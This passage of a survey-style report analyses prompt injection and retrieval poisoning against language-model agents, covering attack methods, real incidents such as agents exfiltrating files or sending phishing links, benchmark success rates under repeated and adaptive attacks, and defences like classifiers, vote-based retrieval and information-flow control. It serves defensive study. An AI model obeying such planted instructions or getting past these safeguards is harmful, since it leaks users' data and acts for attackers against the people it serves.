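David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain control of the model's tools, and limit what those tools can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. He warns that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, and websites adopted better protections only after a decade of breaches.

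His argument is based on how models work rather than on measured attack rates, so it gives good reason to doubt that a model alone can ever guarantee safety, but it does not show how low the attacks' success rate can go. His claim that models make no distinction between data and instructions is slightly too strong, because a trained model often responds differently to the same sentence in a document and in a user's message. But because the model learned this distinction, an attacker can search for text that defeats it.

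### What an attacker gains from the model's tools

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions where a system will retrieve them, such as on a web page, in a code repository or in an email. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

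They demonstrated this on code-completion tools, on applications they had built and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and instructions on the page affected it even when the user couldn't see them. These were individual examples, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

Greshake and colleagues grouped the threats by consequence, including data theft, fraud, unauthorised access and manipulated answers. A model without tools can do some harm, for example by giving a false summary of a document, but an attacker can do much more through a model that has tools. In the worst case, according to David C, the attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

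For private data to leak, an agent needs three abilities: to read private data, to read text that outsiders can write, and to send information out. The email agent has all three. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of leak, although other harm may still be possible:

| Ability removed | What a hidden instruction could still do |
|---|---|
| Reading private data | Make the agent send messages, but with nothing private to put in them |
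| Reading outsiders' text | Nothing, because the instruction never reaches the agent |
| Sending information out | Distort the summary that the user receives |

An agent can send information out without an email account. A request to a website carries information to whoever runs the site, so an agent that reads a company's files and browses the web may have all three abilities. Some attacks need no private data. For example, an agent that can make payments or delete files can do serious damage if it follows one hidden instruction.

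Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the company's tests of the model, notes that one planted web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. The attacker therefore does not have to choose a victim. Greshake and colleagues described how an email assistant could also spread an attack by reading a hidden instruction and then including it in the messages it sends to other people's assistants.

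### Whether the planted text is retrieved at all

A planted instruction has no effect if the system never retrieves it, but many early experiments did not test retrieval. They placed the planted text directly in the context window, or had the user ask about the latest email and made that email the malicious one. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested planted text that had to compete with genuine documents.

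The researchers used 11 public collections, each with 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, on subjects such as finance, medicine and general knowledge. For each of 100 ordinary queries per collection, they added one malicious document and checked whether an embedding search ranked it in the top five. A document that contained only the attacker's instruction was never retrieved.

Adapting the malicious document to the search made it much more likely to be retrieved. The attacker could not read the collection or see inside any of the models, but knew the target query and could send text to the embedding model the search used. The search retrieved the adapted document almost every time on most of the collections, and usually more than 80 percent of the time on two harder ones. Preparing a document for one query cost about 21 cents with OpenAI's embedding model.

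The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, as in the experiments with planted false facts. The number of genuine documents close to the query mattered more. On the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document's similarity to the query averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether agents would act on the retrieved text. They gave agents the archived mailbox of an employee of Enron, an energy company whose emails became a public research collection. They asked the agents ten questions about the mailbox and planted one email for each question. The table shows how often one of their two versions of the attack achieved its goal, averaged over five runs. The other version did better in three of the eight cases, all of which involved running code, but by at most 6 percentage points.

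| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, % | GPT-4o-mini, % |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gives a fixed answer | 16 | 4 |
| One agent emails a fraudulent link to all the user's contacts | 98 | 84 |
| One agent runs code that steals access keys | 2 | 22 |
| A group of agents runs code that steals access keys | 80 | 36 |

The paper's summary highlights the 80 percent figure, but a single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the code. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran the code in the group had little basis for treating it as suspicious, because it received the code from another agent and never saw the email or the user's question. They also changed the planted instruction for the group test, so the number of agents may not explain the whole difference.

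GPT-4o was more likely than GPT-4o-mini to send the fraudulent link but less likely to run suspicious code on its own. Sending an email is routine for an email assistant, so a model that screens for dangerous-looking requests may miss an attack that uses an ordinary one.

Another experiment tested 11 open models with a document that demanded a fixed answer. The document was added to the collection, so the search had to retrieve it before it could affect the model. Versions trained to follow instructions were generally easier to hijack than the base versions, and larger models were no safer. This fits the explanation that the attack exploits the ability to follow instructions, which developers want their models to have.

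Chang and colleagues did not test hybrid search or reranking, and they acknowledge that either could weaken the attack. Splitting documents and reranking sharply reduced the success of older attacks that used false facts, though an attacker who prepared for those steps could overcome them. The attacker also needs a good guess at which embedding model the system uses. A document prepared with one small open model was retrieved only 10 percent of the time by OpenAI's model, while documents prepared with OpenAI's model were retrieved by other models 74 percent of the time on average.

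Some systems take in malicious text without searching for it. An agent told to read all new email will read any malicious message, and an assistant that summarises whatever page is open will read any instructions hidden in that page. The barrier that Chang and colleagues describe mainly protects systems that pick a few passages from a large collection.

### Incidents

Attackers and security researchers have found such weaknesses in working products. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, resembled the email example. According to Chang and colleagues, it let attackers use a malicious email to extract sensitive data without direct interaction with the user. In January 2026, a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant involved calendar invitations, which also let outsiders put text in front of someone's assistant.

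Hidden text has also appeared in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut. Judges and the other side's lawyers have to read these filings. If one of them relied on a model's summary, the hidden text could slant it in favour of whoever wrote the filing, which would do harm even if no data left the court.

More recent reports describe attempts by criminals. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. In October, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI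 Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

A malicious page is good evidence that someone is trying the attack, but not that an agent has made a payment. Security companies can find hidden text on public websites fairly easily, whereas a successful attack may leave traces only in the victim's records. These companies also sell protection, which gives them a reason to publicise the threat. The number of successful attacks could be much lower or higher than the companies' reports suggest.

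### How often hidden instructions work on recent models

The best comparison between developers comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to break AI models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one competition in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?*, written with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark from 28 new scenarios in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or uses other tools. The attacker tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or transferring money.

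Gray Swan's participants found the attacks by trying them on leading models. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that tended to work on several models. The next table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder, and the rest are from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts, % |
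|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9 |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5, 0.5 percent against Opus 4.8 and 3.1 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic warns that its figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable, because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

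Anthropic has an interest in these results, but the test may have favoured its competitors in one way. The Claude models were tested without additional safeguards, while the others were tested through their public services, which may include some. However, Anthropic helped to build the benchmark, and the attacks date from early 2026. A developer that knows what kinds of attack a competition produced can train later models to resist them, so the newest models may do better on this benchmark than against unfamiliar attacks.

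Luna is the most robust of the three models in OpenAI's own tests, but the least robust in Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average success rates for indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests as 3.77 percent against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. The two sets of tests used different attacks, and an attack success rate depends on the attacks as well as the model.

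The same OpenAI results show why tests of direct attacks are a poor guide to an agent's safety. Direct attacks, which an automated attacker typed into the chat, succeeded against Sol about 0.05 percent of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability r, the formula used for the false memory entry gives the chance of at least one success in n attempts:

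1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

This formula greatly overestimates attackers' success on an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, and that 63 percent of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts. With r at 0.047, the formula predicts 99 percent.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose, for example, the attacks never work in 37 percent of the scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7 percent, but more attempts help only in the vulnerable scenarios.

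| Attempts | Same chance in every scenario, % | Two groups of scenarios, % | Measured, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 34.1 | 33.6 |
| 100 | 99.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The numbers for the two groups were chosen to match the first and last measurements, so only the middle row tests the idea. That row agrees closely, but many other mixtures would fit about as well, so it doesn't prove that there are exactly two groups. But whenever the chance of success differs between scenarios and the attempts within each scenario are independent, putting the average chance into the formula overstates how often repeated attempts succeed.

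The measured rates may also cover more than indirect injection. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has one chart for indirect attacks alone and another that adds direct attacks and attempts to make the model produce forbidden content. The Decoder's short report does not distinguish between the two charts. This uncertainty affects how well the 63 percent measures attacks through retrieved text, but not the conclusion that the attempts were not independent.

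Newer tests show the same pattern. In a coding test of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. An operator who knows only the average rate could therefore underestimate the danger to a few tasks and overestimate it for the others.

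If an attacker sends the same malicious email to 10,000 agents and it succeeds 0.2 percent of the time, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence makes the actual number vary more widely, because a text that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others.

### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with fixed attacks measures how well a model resists those attacks. A real attacker can change the text after each failure and needs to find only one version that works. If r(a) is the success rate of attack a, the best attack in any fixed set gives only a lower limit on what is possible:

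max r(a) over the attacks tested ≤ max r(a) over all possible attacks

A low score does not show whether the two sides are close together or far apart. Trying more attacks reduces the uncertainty only if they resemble what future attackers will try. Fixed sets of attacks also become easier for new models. Anthropic stopped reporting results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

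Anthropic has therefore added tests with attackers who refine their methods. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker is an automated system from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, professional testers developed the attacks, and each scenario allows ten attempts. The table compares these results with those on the fixed benchmark. All the models reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards.

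| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Coding: scenarios broken | Computer use: scenarios broken | Browser: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

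Sonnet 5 did worst of the four on the fixed attacks but best in the coding and browser tests. Mythos 5 came second on the fixed attacks, yet attackers succeeded in more than half of its browser scenarios. The tests differ in tasks and number of attempts, so attackers adapting cannot explain every change in the ranking. Even so, the fixed benchmark alone would have badly misled an operator choosing a model for a browser agent.

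The attacker in the coding test practised on the same scenarios but against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used the resulting attacks on the new ones. This makes the test less adaptive than it sounds, and an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might break more than 13 scenarios. When Anthropic published the system card, it was still preparing a public competition with rewards for successful attacks on Opus 5.

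In other respects, the tests are harder on the model than many real attacks would be. The attacker in the coding and computer-use tests could practise on the exact scenarios. An outsider usually doesn't know which instructions and tools a company has given its agent, and repeated failures increase the chance that someone notices. Both obstacles are smaller for popular products, because attackers can practise on their own copy before they send anything to a victim.

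## Defences and what they cost

An operator can apply defences before storing a document, after a search returns it, while the model reads it, or when the model tries to act on it. Defending at only one of these points is not enough, because a filter that looks for commands will let a false date through, and a vote among passages won't stop an instruction in the one email the user asked about. Most defences also slow the system down, discard some harmless text or rule out some tasks. These drawbacks apply to every question, including the vast majority that involve no attack.

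### Before a search

The first defence is to limit who can write to the collection. The shop with the outdated returns policy could let only two employees edit policy pages and require each to approve the other's changes. That would keep outsiders from planting a policy unless they stole both employees' accounts, but it would not catch a careless edit that both employees missed. Many collections also take in outsiders' text by design. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) lists product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages among the legitimate channels an attacker can use. Closing those channels would also deprive the assistant of everything useful in them. A less drastic compromise is to keep reviews in a separate collection that the agent with the refund tool never searches.

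A provenance record shows where a passage came from, who added it and when. Search software can use it to rank the latest version of a policy first, and it is especially useful for an assistant's memory. If the note "Fujimori took office on July 27" includes the address of its source page, an operator who learns that the page is false can delete every note based on it. The record has to be preserved each time the text is split, summarised or saved. It also doesn't make the passage true, and models make poor use of the information they have about a source's reliability.

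Permission checks at query time address the leak of the confidential plan to close an office. The software compares each passage with the rights of the person asking, and it should do so during the search, not afterwards. If the search returns its five best passages and the software then removes four that the employee may not read, the model has to answer from one passage, even if the collection holds dozens that the employee could open. A search restricted to readable passages would supply five. The index needs its own copy of every file's permissions to do this, and if the copy is a day out of date, a revoked permission keeps working for a day. The check also doesn't protect a file that someone accidentally shared with the whole company, because the recorded permission is wrong.

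Cleaning pages before indexing them removes some hidden instructions. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey in which Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on about 11,700 pages. Roughly 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. An assistant loses little if the indexing software deletes those parts.

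*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured the effect of defences on 6,200 test pages in the style of social media, using open models. Without defences, the models followed 24.9 percent of the planted instructions. Removing undisplayed text cut this to 13.1 percent. Also standardising unusual characters and requiring the model to cite a passage for every sentence cut it to 4.7 percent. On 2,350 real web pages, with attacks adapted by testers, the rate fell from 28.9 to 5.4 percent. Removing undisplayed text added about 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of one second, and the two cleaning steps together lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about 2 percentage points. About half of the attacks that still worked were ordinary visible sentences, which no cleaning program can delete without also deleting content.

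Good coverage of a subject also gives some protection against false facts. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that attacks succeeded less often as researchers added relevant content to the collections. Adding content helps least with obscure subjects, where an operator may have nothing more to add.

### Removing copies and detecting conflicts

After the search, a program can remove duplicate passages. In the example of the inauguration date, this would leave one article that gives July 27 and two that give July 28. The program that Metales and colleagues tested recognised most trimmed reprints but none of the versions that language models had reworded, so this defence works better against ordinary syndication than against an attacker. If the shop's old and new returns policies differ only in "60" and "30", a program might also treat them as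 copies and keep the old one. Removing passages improves accuracy by a large amount only if it removes nearly all the hard distractors.

Other methods look for contradictions between a passage and the model's memory. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TCR, which uses two encoders. The first places a statement close to its contradiction, because both concern the same subject, and the second places them far apart. A passage that scores high on the first and low on the second is on topic but contradicts the model's memory. A third signal estimates whether the model could answer without any passage. TCR turns the three numbers into a short sequence of vectors that it adds before the prompt.

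On statements derived from Wikidata, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for a plain prompt. It adds 0.3 percent to the model's parameters and keeps 94 percent of the model's speed. It is unclear whether TCR protects against false passages. According to the paper's summary, it reduces cases in which misleading text overrides the model by 29.3 points. But in the detailed results for Llama-3-8B, the measure of such cases rises from 19.5 to 61.9. The paper marks lower values of this measure as better, so either that marking or the claimed reduction must be wrong.

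Ye and colleagues also suggest a simple rule of trusting the model's memory when the third signal is above 0.7. The models they tested replaced their own answer with the passage's about 42 percent of the time when that signal was below 0.3, and 4 percent of the time when it was above 0.7. Like any method that treats confidence as reliability, this rule would keep outdated answers such as Boluarte.

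Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, assume the opposite, that the retrieved text is right. Their method extracts facts from the passages in the form "Fujimori – president of – Peru", links them into a graph and collects chains of facts relevant to the question. It then measures how uncertain the model becomes when given each chain, using entropy, which is low when one answer has most of the probability. A model that gives "Boluarte" 0.9 and one other name 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a chain leaves it evenly divided among four names, the entropy is 2 bits. The method keeps the chains that raise entropy by more than a threshold, on the theory that they are correcting a mistaken memory.

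TruthfulRAG raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on four datasets from 68.6 percent with ordinary retrieval to 78.8 percent, 2.3 points above another published method. Where the retrieved text and the model's memory agreed, accuracy changed by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The tests suited the method's assumption that retrieved text is more reliable than memory, because the model answered only 18.6 percent of the questions correctly from memory. A planted falsehood that contradicts a correct memory would also raise entropy, and TruthfulRAG would then pass it on as a correction. The method can help when a model's knowledge is outdated, but operators should not expect it to protect against corpus poisoning. It also needs extra runs of the model to extract the facts and test each chain.

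### Answering from each passage separately

When all the passages share one prompt, a single planted text can determine the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which avoids this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote.

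Suppose a search returns ten passages about the start of Fujimori's term. Seven lead the model to answer July 28, two lead it to answer July 27, and it abstains on the last because that passage contains no date. An attacker who replaces one passage can at worst move one vote from July 28 to July 27.

| Passages replaced | Votes for July 28, at worst | Votes for July 27, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
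| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

The answer survives two replacements, whatever the planted passages contain. In general, if the leader has a votes and the runner-up has b, the leader stays ahead after r replacements as long as

a − r > b + r, or a − b > 2r

Xiang and colleagues do the same calculation using the passages the attacker leaves alone. Here the eight untouched passages split five to two in the worst case, with one abstention. The gap of three is larger than the two votes the attacker controls.

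Unusually for a defence, this guarantee does not depend on which attacks the researchers tried. It holds even if the attacker knows the model, the question and the defence in full.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "July 28" and "the 28th of July" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG has two solutions. One extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and asks the model for a final answer based only on the frequent keywords. The other adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. No passage can contribute more than 1 to any token's total, which limits its influence.

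If an attacker planted one of the ten passages, the defence by Xiang and colleagues could still guarantee a correct answer to 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of short-answer questions. It also reduced the success rates of two actual attacks, which had exceeded 90 percent in some tests, to 15 percent or less. The tests used small models from 2023 and at most 100 questions per set.

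RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Its ten separate runs did not take ten times as long because each run reads only one passage. When there was no attack, the defence reduced accuracy on questions only slightly, but it made longer texts worse. With Mistral-7B, the quality score of generated biographies fell from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on how the system combined the answers.

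The method fails when answering a question requires combining several passages. To find out whether Peru's president has a majority in Congress, a model might need one passage that names her party and another that lists the seats. Given either passage alone, the model abstains, so there are no answers to count. Putting passages into groups of two or three helps, but then one planted passage corrupts the whole group's answer. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting those that need several into parts.

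The majority can also be wrong without any attack. If nine old pages name Boluarte as president and one new page names Fujimori, the vote is nine to one for Boluarte, and no attacker could easily change it. The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer. Duplicate pages distort the vote in the same way. The guarantee no longer holds once half the passages are planted.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that RobustRAG loses too much information when it reduces answers to keywords or probabilities. Their method also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses those answers only to decide which passages to trust. A classifier checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The program then finds the largest set of passages with no contradictions among them and gives the full text of that set to the model. If two sets are equally large, it chooses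 the one with higher-ranked passages.

Ten passages require 45 comparisons and a search through 1,024 possible sets, which a computer finishes in milliseconds. With twenty passages, there are 190 comparisons and about a million sets. For more than twenty, Shen and colleagues work with samples. Their main guarantee assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and that the classifier rarely misses a contradiction.

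The two methods also treat a passage's rank differently. Xiang and colleagues ignore it because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues use it, arguing that search engines have spent more than two decades making their top results hard for attackers to reach. Trusting rank is a reasonable bet for web search but a poor one for a company's own embedding search, where attackers in laboratory tests got planted texts into the top five almost every time.

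### Answers that a defence spoils

An attack success rate measured with a defence on shows only part of the defence's effect, so Dahal and Xiong repeated their comparison with each defence on and off. They tested an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method; TrustRAG, which filters passages and then resolves conflicts; and a prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 100 questions from Google users, with one planted passage among the five retrieved.

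| Defence | Answers that contain the false claim | Answers that endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword method | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| Cautious prompt | 70 | 55 |

TrustRAG looks slightly worse than the keyword method in the first column and much better in the second, because many of its answers mention the false claim only to question it. The cautious prompt made results worse on both measures. In the experiments described earlier, however, Dai and colleagues found that instructions to check for false information greatly reduced the success of such attacks. The two studies used different models and wordings, so an operator who adds a warning to a prompt should test whether it helps.

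On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, the keyword method stopped 15 answers from containing the false claim and caused 15 others to contain it. Its answers endorsed the claim on 38 percent of the 79 questions that the judge could decide, compared with 35 percent of all 100 questions without a defence. This would be expected if answering from isolated passages fails on questions that need several. TrustRAG prevented 20 failures and caused 20 new ones, but when Dahal and Xiong read those answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions and only 6 of the new failures.

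They also tested detectors that make the system abstain when the search scores look abnormal. With one planted passage, a detector caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the false claim. When all five passages were planted, it caught none, perhaps because no genuine passage was left for comparison.

Zhurekbay and colleagues found similarly uneven results for five published defences. RobustRAG made most attacks much less successful, but two still succeeded 42 and 44 percent of the time against Llama-3.1-8B on questions that need information from several pages. When TrustRAG was used with GPT-4o-mini on the same questions, all five attacks succeeded at least 60 percent of the time. These rates may overstate the danger if they count answers that mention the false claim without endorsing it.

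### Training the model to rank its instructions

Hidden instructions need a different approach, since there may be only one document and nothing to compare it with. The simplest measure is to mark retrieved text as untrusted, for example by surrounding it with labels and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. This works only if the model follows the labels. Ahmed and colleagues describe StruQ, a method that reserves special tokens for the boundary between instructions and data, and note that a model not trained on that format may ignore the tokens.

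Developers can also train a model on conflicts between instructions, rewarding it when it obeys the operator over the user and either one over a document. Ahmed and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues with introducing this order of authority. Anthropic trains its Claude models in a similar way, exposing them to instructions planted in simulated web pages and rewarding them for identifying and refusing those instructions.

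Such training requires nothing extra from the operator when a user asks a question, but only someone with access to the weights can do it. It may also make a model too reluctant to follow instructions in a document when the user wants them followed, as with an installation manual.

Ahmed and colleagues built a system for operators who cannot retrain their model. It screens the user's message, assembles the prompt so that retrieved text ranks below the operator's policy, and checks the answer before the user sees it. In tests with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on 5,080 harmless and malicious samples, it cut the attack success rate from 71.4 to 11.3 percent, compared with 38.6 percent for the best single-layer defence. It wrongly blocked 4.8 percent of harmless requests and added a median delay of 61 milliseconds. The attack success rates combine attacks typed into the chat with attacks in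 documents, and the study excluded attacks that need access to a model's internals.

### Classifiers that look for injections

An injection classifier is a separate, usually small, model that reads incoming text and flags likely attacks before the main model acts on them. This is difficult mainly because the same sentence can be harmless in one place and malicious in another. For example, "Delete all previous output" belongs in a manual for a disk tool but not in a news report.

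Rai trained a classifier with half a billion parameters that takes both the user's question and the passage as input. It detected 99.4 percent of the attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the harmless texts. When the same sentence appeared once in a harmless context and once in a malicious one, the classifier labelled both correctly in 75 percent of pairs, compared with 54 percent for a widely used public classifier and 17.5 percent for a keyword filter. Another public classifier detected 90 percent of the attacks but also flagged 69 percent of the harmless texts, which would make it useless in most products.

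The 99.4 percent figure comes from test text generated by the same process as the training text, and Rai does not claim that the classifier resists attackers who adapt to it. The classifier caught almost none of the false facts from PoisonedRAG, because they contain no instructions. Each check took 293 to 404 milliseconds, well above Rai's target of 100.

Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when attacks are rare. The survey of 1.2 billion web addresses found planted instructions on about one page in 100,000. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flags 2.6 percent of pages would raise about 2,600 false alarms for each real attack. The true figure is probably lower, since Rai's harmless texts included deliberately difficult ones and the survey may have missed some attacks. But an agent that abandons its task at every alarm would still fail far more often because of the classifier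 than because of attackers. Dropping the flagged passage and continuing does much less harm, unless the passage contained the answer.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

All the defences described so far leave some chance that the model will follow instructions a stranger has put in the retrieved text. Another kind of design limits the consequences if it does.

One defence is to fix the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose the user asks an agent to send this week's invoices to the accountant. A first model, which sees only this request, writes a plan: find the messages with invoices, look up the accountant in the address book, send the files. A second model reads the messages and returns the invoices, but it has no tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan. If a message contains an instruction to send the invoices elsewhere, the second model may well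 follow it, but it cannot add a step or change the recipient. CaMeL is a published design of this kind.

The design protects the choice of actions but not the content. The second model could still return a forged invoice, and the accountant might pay it. The design also rules out tasks where the next step depends on a document's contents. "Do whatever my accountant asks for in her last email" cannot be fully planned in advance, because the steps are in the email. An operator can allow exceptions for particular senders, but then has to verify the sender without relying on the message's text.

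Information-flow control, which FIDES applies to agents, attaches two labels to each piece of data. One states whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines x and y into a new text z, the program calculates the labels of z:

trust(z) = min( trust(x), trust(y) )

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When two pieces of text are combined, the result is only as trusted as the less trusted piece, and only people allowed to read both may read it. Before each action, the program checks the labels that record trust and permitted readers against fixed rules. For example, untrusted data may not determine the recipient, and only listed readers may receive the text. If the invoices list the user and the accountant as readers, the program blocks sending them to a stranger, whatever the stranger's email says.

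The labels can only become stricter, so they also block harmless work. Suppose the agent writes a summary of an invoice, which the user and the accountant may read, and a personnel file, which the user and the head of staff may read. Only the user may read the summary. The program will not send it to the accountant, even if it contains only the invoice total. Somebody then has to review the text and release it, and this happens more often when a task combines more documents.

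A cruder limit stops a session from combining private data, outsiders' text and a way to send information out. An operator could switch off outgoing messages in any session that has read both private files and an outsider's text. This would restrict email assistants considerably, since much of their job is replying to outsiders with information from the mailbox. It would barely affect a research assistant that only writes summaries for its user.

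An outgoing channel is easy to overlook. VentureBeat describes a case from early 2026 involving Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with files on the user's computer. Security researchers at PromptArmor planted a document in a folder the user had connected, and the agent sent confidential files to the attacker without asking for approval. The product restricted which internet addresses the agent could reach, but the agent sent the files through one that was allowed.

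Asking the user to approve risky actions closes some of these gaps. It works when the request is specific, such as "Send three invoices to this address?", and when requests are rare enough that people read them. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks it is unfair to tell ordinary users to watch for suspicious actions.

### Rates with and without safeguards

Anthropic has published the most detailed comparisons of a model with and without added safeguards. It tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

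| Model | Model alone | With the first safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The improved safeguards, mainly better classifiers and a better response to what they detect, made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with them was safer than the newer Opus 4.5 without them. The first safeguards had done very little, and for Opus 4.5 they stopped only one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A company's claim that its product has injection filters is therefore little evidence of how safe the product is.

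Safeguards helped less when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat's account of the system card, attackers succeeded on the first attempt 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the later computer-use test of Opus 5 had 14 scenarios. If this test had the same number, the safeguards stopped attacks from succeeding in three scenarios, too few for a precise estimate. The setting mattered far more than the safeguards, since 200 attempts against the same model in a restricted coding environment all failed even without safeguards.

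In the computer-use test described earlier, later models did better without any safeguards, though the scenarios may not have been identical.

The Decoder reports that with Auto Mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Auto Mode adds a scan of incoming text and a second check that blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7 percent for Opus 5 and 0.93 percent for Sonnet 5. Those figures are probably shares of attempts, not scenarios, because attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios (8.5 percent) when Opus 5 had no safeguards.

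The risk could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If attackers could succeed in 2.3 percent of the situations a browser agent meets, a random sample of 129 would still show no successes about 5 percent of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The scenarios were not a random sample, and real attackers may make more than the ten attempts the test allowed.

The Decoder also writes that an attacker has to get past the two layers of Auto Mode independently. If each layer missed 10 percent of attacks, both would miss 1 percent if their misses were unrelated, but up to 10 percent if the same attacks tended to get past both. The second layer checks actions rather than text, which is a good reason to expect different mistakes, but an attack that asks for a routine action might pass both.

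### Attackers who know the defence

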